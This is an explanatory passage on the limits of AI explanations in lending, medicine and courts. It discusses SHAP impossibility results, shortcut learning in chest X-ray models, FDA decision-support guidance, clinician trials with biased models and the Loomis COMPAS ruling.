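In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, yet Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The maps that barely changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in any picture without using a trained model. If a map mostly traces outlines, it will look sensible on an X-ray whether or not the network has learned anything about disease.

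Later papers dispute what the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the results depend on the task. Guided BackProp passed when the images contained several objects and it was known which one determined the correct label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that strong signals in the lower layers tend to keep influencing the output after the upper layers are randomized, so even a good map need not change completely. It also shows that uninformative maps can easily score well, since a map that resembles random noise changes every time.

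These criticisms are reasons against using the tests to rank methods. But they don't justify judging a map by its appearance, because a fully randomized network has learned nothing that a map could show.

### What an attribution doesn't reveal about small changes

Researchers have also proved limits that no choice of comparison file can remove. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output for the comparison data *μ*:

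$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own effect whenever the model just adds up separate effects. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the comparison file to the applicant's.

Completeness ties the attribution to a comparison file that may be very different from the applicant's. Suppose she earns $40,000, and the comparison file is identical except for an income of $80,000. Here are the scores three models would give her at different incomes, where higher is better.

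| | $40,000 | $45,000 | $80,000 | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 55 | 70 | −20 |
| Model B | 50 | 45 | 70 | −20 |
| Model C | 50 | 50 | 70 | −20 |

All three attributions are correct and identical, but a $5,000 raise would help the applicant under model A, hurt her under model B and make no difference under model C.

The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose someone wants to know which of two ways a model behaves near the applicant, for instance whether her score rises or falls with a small raise. She may use any rule *h* that answers from the attributions. The rule's specificity is its worst-case chance of being right when the first answer is true, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. Then

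$$\text{Specificity}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sensitivity}(h)$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and always giving the first answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. No rule based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better than either.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary over a small range around the applicant's value, that the comparison data include values outside that range, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior near the applicant with a few bends elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. It doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. Nair and colleagues discuss monotonic models, which can be built so that a higher income never lowers the score. That rules out model B but not model C, so an applicant could still work for a raise that doesn't change the score.

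A worst-case theorem doesn't show that such errors are common, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They then tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images.

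This is compatible with the FinRegLab study, where SHAP clearly beat random choice at finding features that would reverse a refusal if they became more favorable. That task is closer to what a comparison with another person measures, so SHAP can be useful for it and still fail to predict the effect of a small raise.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. In one example, they ask whether a 5% change in any of 10 features can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A lender with access to its own model could feasibly do that many runs.

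### Explanations that rule nothing out

A letter that only repeated Marta's score would be perfectly faithful but would tell her nothing new. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when more elaborate explanations are similarly uninformative.

They start with everything the recipient already knows about the lender's model *f*, which leaves a set *F* of models it could be. After learning the output for her own file *x*₀, she can rule out every model that gives a different one. After receiving the explanation *E*, she can also rule out every model that would have produced a different explanation. The two remaining sets are

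$$F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in F : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in F_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}$$

Now draw a random sample *S* of other files. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that it rules out a pattern of outputs on *S* that was possible before:

$$\Pr\big(F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

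After an uninformative explanation, every combination of outputs for other applicants that was possible before is still possible. The results depend on how much the recipient knows about the model. Several concern decision trees, which sort people with a series of yes-or-no questions.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | A function whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
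| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| If-then rule with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |

The result for SHAP holds because an applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for files that share at least one exact value with hers, such as the same income to the dollar. A tree of unlimited depth can put every other applicant in a tiny region of their own and change all their outcomes without changing her SHAP values. A tree limited to three questions per applicant can't do this, because it has at most eight possible outputs.

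For additive models, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, so the explanation is faithful. But Günther and colleagues prove that it is still uninformative if contributions can change arbitrarily sharply between nearby values. A model might deduct 20 points for an income of $38,000 and none for $38,100, so knowing the deduction at one income wouldn't tell the applicant what it is at another. To give an informative explanation, the lender has to use a simple model and tell the applicant how simple it is.

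An if-then rule with no exceptions is informative even for very deep decision trees, because everyone it covers gets the same decision. The nearest counterfactual is also informative, because any smaller change would leave the decision the same. In practice, programs search for a close counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the nearest. Receiving more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

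The definition is strict because it counts only what the recipient can conclude with certainty. An applicant might reasonably assume that the output of a bank's model doesn't jump with every hundred-dollar change, and she could then draw a probable conclusion from a SHAP value. Günther and colleagues leave such conclusions to future work. They accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional mistake does little harm. Their theorems cover tabular data, not text or images.

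A dishonest provider can make an explanation hide a discriminatory factor. But the theorems apply equally to a lender that computes every value correctly and reports it honestly.

### The applicant with $4,000

The 32-year-old applicant whose bank told her to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000 plans to save the difference and reapply. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues list three things she may assume about this advice, none of which the bank has promised.

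She assumes that more is at least as good. If $14,000 is enough, then $16,000 should be too, and so should a higher income. She also assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She may assume that similar people would get similar advice, so if a friend of about the same age and income is also refused, she will tell him to save $10,000.

All of these assumptions can fail in a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. Günther and colleagues plot an example in which raising a feature beyond the suggested value leads to refusal again, and the same advice would fail for someone with slightly different data. The applicant can't tell from the bank's letter whether its model behaves like this.

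Attributions can be unstable in the same way. Günther and colleagues examined a heart disease model's predictions for a 43-year-old patient and the 50 most similar patients. In one case, age had positive SHAP values for some similar patients and negative ones for others of nearly the same age. In another, the SHAP values for age rose steadily from younger to older patients, but raising only the patient's age lowered the predicted risk. Changing the age had also changed the SHAP values of the other features, which the plot for age didn't show.

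A simplified imitation of a model has a related problem. In a single-feature example from Wachter and colleagues, the imitation shows the score rising or falling with that feature depending on how wide a range of values the imitation covers.

Defenders propose reporting how far an explanation holds. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative if the provider states a region around it where the decision stays favorable. SHAP values also become informative if the provider guarantees that they vary little among similar people. The region may be tiny, but if the bank says that its advice holds only while the applicant is 32, she at least knows not to rely on it for a two-year plan.

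### Many equally good models

Even a stable and faithful reason may depend on which model the lender happened to choose. Suppose a lender trains two models on the same records. One relies mainly on late payments and the other on card use, and they predict defaults equally well because people who pay late also tend to use most of their credit. If an applicant is refused under both models, the main reason will be late payments under the first and card use under the second. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, found that explanations from nearly equally good models can be inconsistent and even contradictory.

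Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this happens on 24 datasets, using SHAP for every model and counting only cases where the models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of comparisons, the two rankings of features had a correlation below 0.5. That cut-off is a judgment call, and a low correlation doesn't always mean that the top reason differs. In one illustration, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the one made of decision trees gives the largest share to prior convictions (38%), while logistic regression gives it to age (42%).

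Models of the same type agreed more often than models of different types. A decision tree can learn that prior convictions matter more for younger defendants, but a standard logistic regression has to give convictions the same weight at every age. The regression can still reach the same prediction by putting more weight on age itself. According to Thackshanaramana's theorem, this source of disagreement disappears if each feature's effect in the real data simply adds to the others. Otherwise, it remains even with more data.

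This is a different problem from an unfaithful explanation, because each reason can accurately describe the model it came from. Regulation B requires lenders to give the factors they actually scored, so either letter could be lawful. But the applicant may take "late payments" as a fact about why she is risky, when an equally accurate model would have produced a different reason.

*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) finds that averaging many models makes explanations more consistent. These explanations can give the true reasons for a loan refusal only if the lender also uses the averaged model to decide. Otherwise, they describe a model that the lender didn't use.

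Marx et al. (2022), in *But Are You Sure?*, propose giving a range of explanations instead of one. With high probability, the range includes the correct explanation of the unknown process that generated the data. An applicant could see from it how uncertain the link between late payments and default is, but not which factor led this lender's model to refuse her.

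## Diagnosis and treatment: what doctors and patients are owed

In a hospital, a doctor usually stands between the software and the patient, so most of the rules concern what the doctor can find out. Patients have weaker rights to reasons than Marta has against her lender. US federal law has no equivalent of the adverse action notice for a diagnosis.

### Software that escapes device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment can count as a device. In December 2016, Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last revised in January, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for the exemption.

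The software must not analyze medical images, or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as lab results and practice guidelines, and it must advise a health professional, not a patient. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on them.

The FDA recommends that the maker meet the last condition by identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. A doctor should be able to judge whether the data came from patients like hers. She should also see relevant facts about the individual patient, including which data are missing. According to the guidance, it helps her to know how the software's logic applied to that patient.

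One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It reads the radiologist's report, not the image, and its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. The program fails the last condition, and is therefore a device, because doctors can't tell which information it uses, how varied the training cases were, or which key variables influenced a recommendation.

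Makers have a commercial reason to explain their software, because an explanation could help a product avoid FDA oversight. But the agency's guidance contains no test of whether an explanation is faithful. A maker could attach SHAP values to a black-box model and argue that doctors can now see the key variables. The FDA mentions usability testing, which can show that doctors understand the list of variables but not that the list reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation could therefore help a product avoid oversight even if it is plausible but false.

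Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because doctors have no time to review the basis for its recommendations. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may not be regulated as a medical device, but one that predicts trouble within 24 hours is, as is a sepsis alarm. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which increases when people are in a hurry.

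The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this as one of the three main changes since 2022. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), more products can now reach the market without the agency's review. The doctor's own review matters more for those products.

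American law exempts some software from device regulation if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations, but software that analyzes images, such as X-rays, remains a device however well its maker explains it. The FDA can demand evidence that such a product is safe and effective, although many devices qualify by being similar enough to one already on sale.

### Model cards in health records

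A separate federal rule covers predictive tools that come with electronic health records. ONC (2024), the federal office for health information technology, introduced it in a voluntary certification program that most large record systems follow. Developers must supply what the office calls a model card, with details such as the tool's purpose, training data and test results. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) confirms that the requirement covers AI tools supplied as part of certified systems.

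A model card describes a model as a whole. A doctor could learn from it that nobody had tested a pneumonia tool outside the hospital that built it, but not why the tool rated her patient as low-risk.

The office, now called ASTP/ONC, has proposed abolishing model cards. It published the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. In August, the office still listed it as a proposal. The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office gives two reasons, a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

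The first of these reasons may hold for doctors, since few have time to read a model card between patients. But a hospital choosing a tool has more time, and a blank under "external testing" would be a good reason to ask questions. Makers that want the FDA exemption would still need to give doctors much of the same information, though the FDA only recommends what to include, whereas certification requires model cards.

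### What the patient hears

Patients have a right to informed consent, so a doctor must explain a treatment's risks and alternatives before the patient agrees to it. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), an influential American case, a federal appeals court required doctors to disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant.

This duty concerns the treatment and covers little of how the doctor came to recommend it. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) concludes that American doctors are generally unlikely to be liable for not mentioning that software helped them. It identifies possible exceptions, such as when the patient asks or the software has an outsized role in the decision.

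Consent can still depend on a model without the patient knowing it. Suppose a doctor tells a man with pneumonia that his risk of dying is 5% and that he can safely recover at home. If the 5% came from a model that applies only to patients in intensive care, he has agreed to recover at home without being told the risk of doing so.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act doesn't cover most medical devices. The Act requires makers of high-risk devices to give hospitals enough information to interpret the output and use it properly. Makers must also design the devices so that staff can oversee them, guard against automation bias and disregard the output when necessary. These duties were to apply from August 2027, but the 2026 amendments delayed them to 2 August 2028. The duties are meant to help the hospital and its staff understand the device, and patients have to get their explanation from the hospital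 and its staff.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but nobody could see what it had learned. Another model learned readable rules from the same records, and one was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

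*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes data in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others, although doctors on the project knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The doctors explained that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and that this treatment lowered their death rate. The project's neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers chose a less accurate model, logistic regression, for use with patients, partly because they feared that the network contained other dangerous patterns that no one had noticed.

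The rule was true of the records, so the error is difficult to catch by testing. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 15% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die. The model correctly predicts 5% for asthma patients. If the hospital then sends them home because their predicted risk is low, three times as many die. The rule would still improve the model's score on old records, and on records from another hospital that also gave asthma patients extra care.

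Caruana and colleagues later trained an interpretable model on the same project's data, which covered 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus the joint effects of some pairs of features. It was about as accurate as the best black-box models they tried, and its curves showed the asthma pattern, along with a similarly suspicious one for a history of chest pain. A doctor can delete or redraw such a curve before anyone uses the model.

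### X-ray models that recognized the hospital

*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a different shortcut. The study used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

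A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two of the hospital systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two, but only 0.815 on X-rays from the third. One reason was that about 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other training site, the National Institutes of Health. A model could therefore do well by recognizing the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861.

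The researchers found that networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly. Heat maps showed that the regions influencing the network included the corners of the image, where technicians place metal markers to indicate left and right. The maps gave a clue about the shortcut, but the lower score at the third system showed that it mattered.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, tested networks trained to detect covid in X-rays. In popular training data, the X-rays of patients with covid came from different sources than those of patients without it. The networks did almost perfectly on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps often highlighted text, markers and the edges of the image.

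DeGrave and colleagues altered these areas to check whether they influenced the output. Swapping the markers between images changed the networks' scores. The researchers also trained a program to turn covid-free images into ones the networks would classify as positive, and looked at what it changed. This is the same kind of test as changing Marta's university, and it gives much stronger evidence than a colored patch on a map.

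### Saliency maps against radiologists' markings

In *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested how well saliency maps locate disease. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. The researchers compared these outlines with maps from seven methods and with markings by a separate group of radiologists.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but every method located abnormalities significantly less well than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, as one would expect from its coarse grid.

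A map can match radiologists poorly and still be faithful to the network. If a network detects pneumonia from a metal marker, a faithful map should highlight the marker and would score badly, while a false map that highlighted the diseased lung would score well. The study is better evidence about whether a doctor can use a map to find the abnormality, and those results are discouraging.

### Can explanations protect doctors from a biased model?

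A map that highlights the wrong place could still be useful if doctors took it as a sign not to trust the output. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomized experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

Each participant saw nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each case, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was responsible. Two cases came without AI as a baseline, six came with a model's predictions, and one came with advice from a fictional colleague. The model was a standard one in three of the six cases and systematically biased in the other three. One biased version tended to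 predict pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps on the X-ray. When the model was biased, the maps could highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in an elderly patient. Without AI, participants were correct in 73.0% of their assessments. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

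| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. Explanations reduced the harm by about 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the reduction could easily be due to chance. The interval also includes the possibility that explanations undo more than half of the harm. Still, the results make it hard to expect that doctors will simply notice the irrelevant highlighting and ignore the model.

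Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a tool without explanations does more harm than good once it is biased for about 20% of patients. For a tool with explanations, the threshold is about 33%. These thresholds are very uncertain, but they show why a model's errors can cancel its benefits without being common.

About two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might have helped them. Written cases also lack the time pressure of a ward and the chance to examine the patient again. Jabbour said in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that there was "still a lot to be done" on explanation tools. The heat maps came from 2022, and better explanations might be more effective.

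Newer studies haven't settled whether they do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but the second gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In another, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations as easy to understand and trustworthy, which shows that the explanations were plausible but not that they were faithful to the model.

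In some studies that reported a benefit from explanations, doctors received only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one example. If an explanation merely makes people more willing to follow advice, it will look helpful in such a study and do harm when the model is wrong.

A more revealing design keeps the advice the same but gives doctors a false explanation for it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this by shuffling the features and their contributions without telling the doctors. But it used only 10 cases, too few to settle how well doctors detect false reasons.

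### Proof of performance or an explanation?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that medicine often relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilizes mood. He would rather have careful proof that a system is accurate for a specific use than an explanation of its outputs.

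In medicine, plausible explanations have also led to treatments that killed patients. After a heart attack, patients with certain extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppress them. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. Any doctor could have followed the reasoning behind the prescriptions, but only a trial showed that it was wrong.

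Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that post hoc explanations can help developers find faults across many cases, but shouldn't reassure a doctor about a single patient. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, the doctor doesn't know whether the network responded to cloudy tissue, the outline of the heart or something else in the same area. She is likely to assume it was whatever she would have looked for. For that reassurance, they recommend thorough testing, including at other hospitals.

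The comparison with drugs is weak because aspirin has the same chemistry in every hospital, while an X-ray model's accuracy can depend on local markers, equipment and the share of patients who are sick. Good results in one hospital may therefore be poor evidence that the model will work in another, and they can stop applying when a hospital changes its scanners.

Good average performance can also hide serious errors. Suppose a model is right for 98% of 900 patients and for 68% of another 100. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports a real case in a network that detects collapsed lungs. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who didn't. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung,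 so the network was best at finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

London could correctly reply that this was a failure of testing and that better testing exposed it. But someone first had to suspect that drains mattered and then label the images by hand. A tester can't check every subgroup, and an explanation can help them choose which ones to check. Even a map that is wrong half the time is useful for this, because the tester then measures the model's error on the subgroup directly.

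The asthma rule is a harder case for London, because more testing on records would have confirmed the rule. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have exposed the problem, but only after asthma patients had gone without the care they needed. The readable rules revealed the problem before anyone was hurt. This is a good argument for interpretable models, or at least for inspecting a model before use. It gives little support to using heat maps at the bedside, since they performed poorly both when compared with radiologists' markings and when tested on the biased model.

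Ploug and Holm (2020) also object on the grounds of patients' rights, arguing in *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics* that patients must be able to contest a diagnosis that software helped to make. To make that possible, they want patients to have information about the data used, the system's possible biases, its performance, and how the work was divided between software and staff.

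A hospital could provide nearly all of this without explaining how the model reached its output, so London's view and the patient's right to contest are more compatible than they seem. With a list of inputs, a patient could notice that his file omits his asthma, unless a false reason led him to look elsewhere, as happened with Marta's letter.

### Microsoft's diagnoses and Utah's prescriptions

Given recent results, insisting on reasons that doctors can check now means giving up more. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented MAI-DxO, a system that asks about a patient's history, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, it does this by simulating a panel of medical experts.

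On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that these were simulations, that the comparison left out specialist teams, and that the study didn't measure whether patients would fare better.

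If a hospital let general physicians reject every diagnosis they wouldn't have reached themselves, it would lose most of the system's advantage on the difficult cases. Accepting every diagnosis would also be unwise, because the system was wrong in about 50 of the 304 cases. A written explanation helps only if doctors can use it to tell which diagnoses are wrong, and the study with the biased model gives little reason to assume they could.

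Doctors can test for many diagnoses directly, which is better than relying on the system's explanation. If MAI-DxO names a rare infection, they can order a test for it, however the system reached that answer. They can also examine its record of questions and test results, which may justify the diagnosis even if the text its simulated experts write doesn't faithfully describe what drove the answer. But if a system predicts that a patient will probably survive at home, no test can confirm this on the day the doctor has to decide.

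Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's assessments with physicians'. That would address some of the gaps in the simulation. But to catch an error like the asthma rule, researchers would also need to know what happens when doctors act on the system's advice.

Utah has allowed the company Nolla Health to use AI to prescribe topical acne treatments in a one-year pilot that began on 5 October 2026. Patients answer health questions and upload photos of their faces, and the software analyzes the photos and chooses a treatment, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

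In a Utah pilot of AI software that issues initial prescriptions, physicians check every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500 patients, they check prescriptions after the software has issued them. They then review only a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Nolla says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, and it sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and observed outcomes.

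This is close to what London recommends, since the state relaxes supervision as evidence of performance accumulates. The task suits that approach because a physician can look at the same photos and judge whether the cream is appropriate without knowing how the software chose it. The treatments are also fairly mild, and weekly check-ins show whether they work. Patients who don't improve go to a human clinician.

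The staged checks are weaker against rare errors. Suppose the software chooses badly for one kind of patient, and 1 in 200 patients is of that kind. The chance that at least one appears among the first 100 patients is about 39%, and among the first 600 it is about 95%. A physician who sees only one or two of them may correct the prescriptions without recognizing a pattern. After that, the monthly outcomes offer the best chance of finding the error, if Nolla breaks them down by the right group of patients.

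## Courts: risk scores, drafted judgments and the duty to give reasons

Courts depend more than hospitals on stated reasons, because a doctor can often order a test to check a diagnosis, but no test can show that four years in prison was the right sentence. Judges must give reasons for their own decisions, and they also review the reasons given by government agencies and employers.

### Why judges and officials must give reasons

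If a trial judge states only the sentence, such as "four years", an appeals court can't tell whether the judge weighed the crime or punished the defendant for his race. In Wisconsin, a judge who imposes a sentence without explaining why has misused their discretion, as Justice Bradley noted in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Reasons also help the losing party, who can see whether the judge understood her argument and whether an appeal is worth the money. The European Court of Human Rights treats reasons as part of a fair trial, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own administration to give them.

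A stated reason also makes later decisions more consistent. Suppose a judge lets a tenant stay because the landlord had accepted late rent for a year. The next tenant with the same history can quote the ruling, and the judge must either follow it or explain the difference. Having to write down reasons can also restrain judges. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they chose a result, tried to justify it in writing and found that the law didn't support it.

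Some of these benefits don't require the stated reason to be the true one. The next tenant can quote the ruling whatever the judge's real motive was, and an appeals court can check whether the argument is sound. But the appeals court will probably miss a judge who punishes a man for his race and writes convincingly about the seriousness of his crime.

### What Wisconsin allowed

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk tool whose workings are secret, rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and his sentencing report included the scores. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years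 of confinement, followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score because its formula was a trade secret, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took his gender into account. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence without a dissent.

On secrecy, Bradley answered that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as how often police had arrested him. He could therefore correct a wrong number of arrests, but he couldn't argue that the score gave arrests too much weight, because neither he nor the court knew how much weight it gave them.

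The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court didn't settle the question, but held that using gender made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him. The law requires clear and convincing evidence of such reliance, which is hard to get when the formula is secret.

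Under the ruling, Wisconsin judges may consider COMPAS when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, set the conditions of supervision, or assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. The score must not determine that last assessment, and judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The distinction is a fine one, because for Loomis, a finding that he couldn't be supervised in the community meant prison.

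Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the developer, Northpointe, has kept the weighting of the factors secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have asked whether the scores rate minority offenders as high-risk too often;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
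- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings might make a judge more cautious, but they don't indicate how far to discount a particular score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk that minority offenders will reoffend still can't tell whether it has done so for the defendant being sentenced.

The most important condition is that the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. This gives the sentence a justification without the score, but the score may still have affected it, since a judge who was undecided until seeing the score can still list the crime and the defendant's record.

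The trial judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight, although the judge had named it as a reason for ruling out probation. Someone could test a similar claim about Marta's loan by changing one factor and rerunning the model, but the only evidence here was the word of the judge whose sentence was being challenged. Psychologists have found reasons to distrust such accounts.

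The judge also described COMPAS as confirming what the other factors showed. But the scores depend largely on criminal history, according to Northpointe's own guide, which Bradley cites. A judge who reads a long criminal record and then becomes more confident because of a high score may be counting the same arrests twice.

Two justices also wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

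### What does the COMPAS score depend on?

The Wisconsin court cited an investigation by ProPublica, which also reported on the ruling in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). ProPublica had obtained the scores of thousands of people in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

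A score that used only age and past arrests could produce such a gap if these differ between the groups, so the gap doesn't establish that the formula uses race. ProPublica therefore also fitted a statistical model to the scores and found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, even after accounting for age, sex, criminal history and later offending.

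Rudin, Wang and Coker disputed this second finding in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), arguing that it depended on assumptions about age that the data contradict. In an invented example of how this can happen, a score depends only on age and is 10 at age 20 and 4 at ages 40 and 60. An analyst who assumes that the score falls in a straight line with age will predict 9, 6 and 3. The 20-year-olds then score 1 point more than predicted, and the 40-year-olds score 2 points less. If most black defendants are 20 and most white defendants are 40, being black will seem to raise the score, although the formula doesn't use race.

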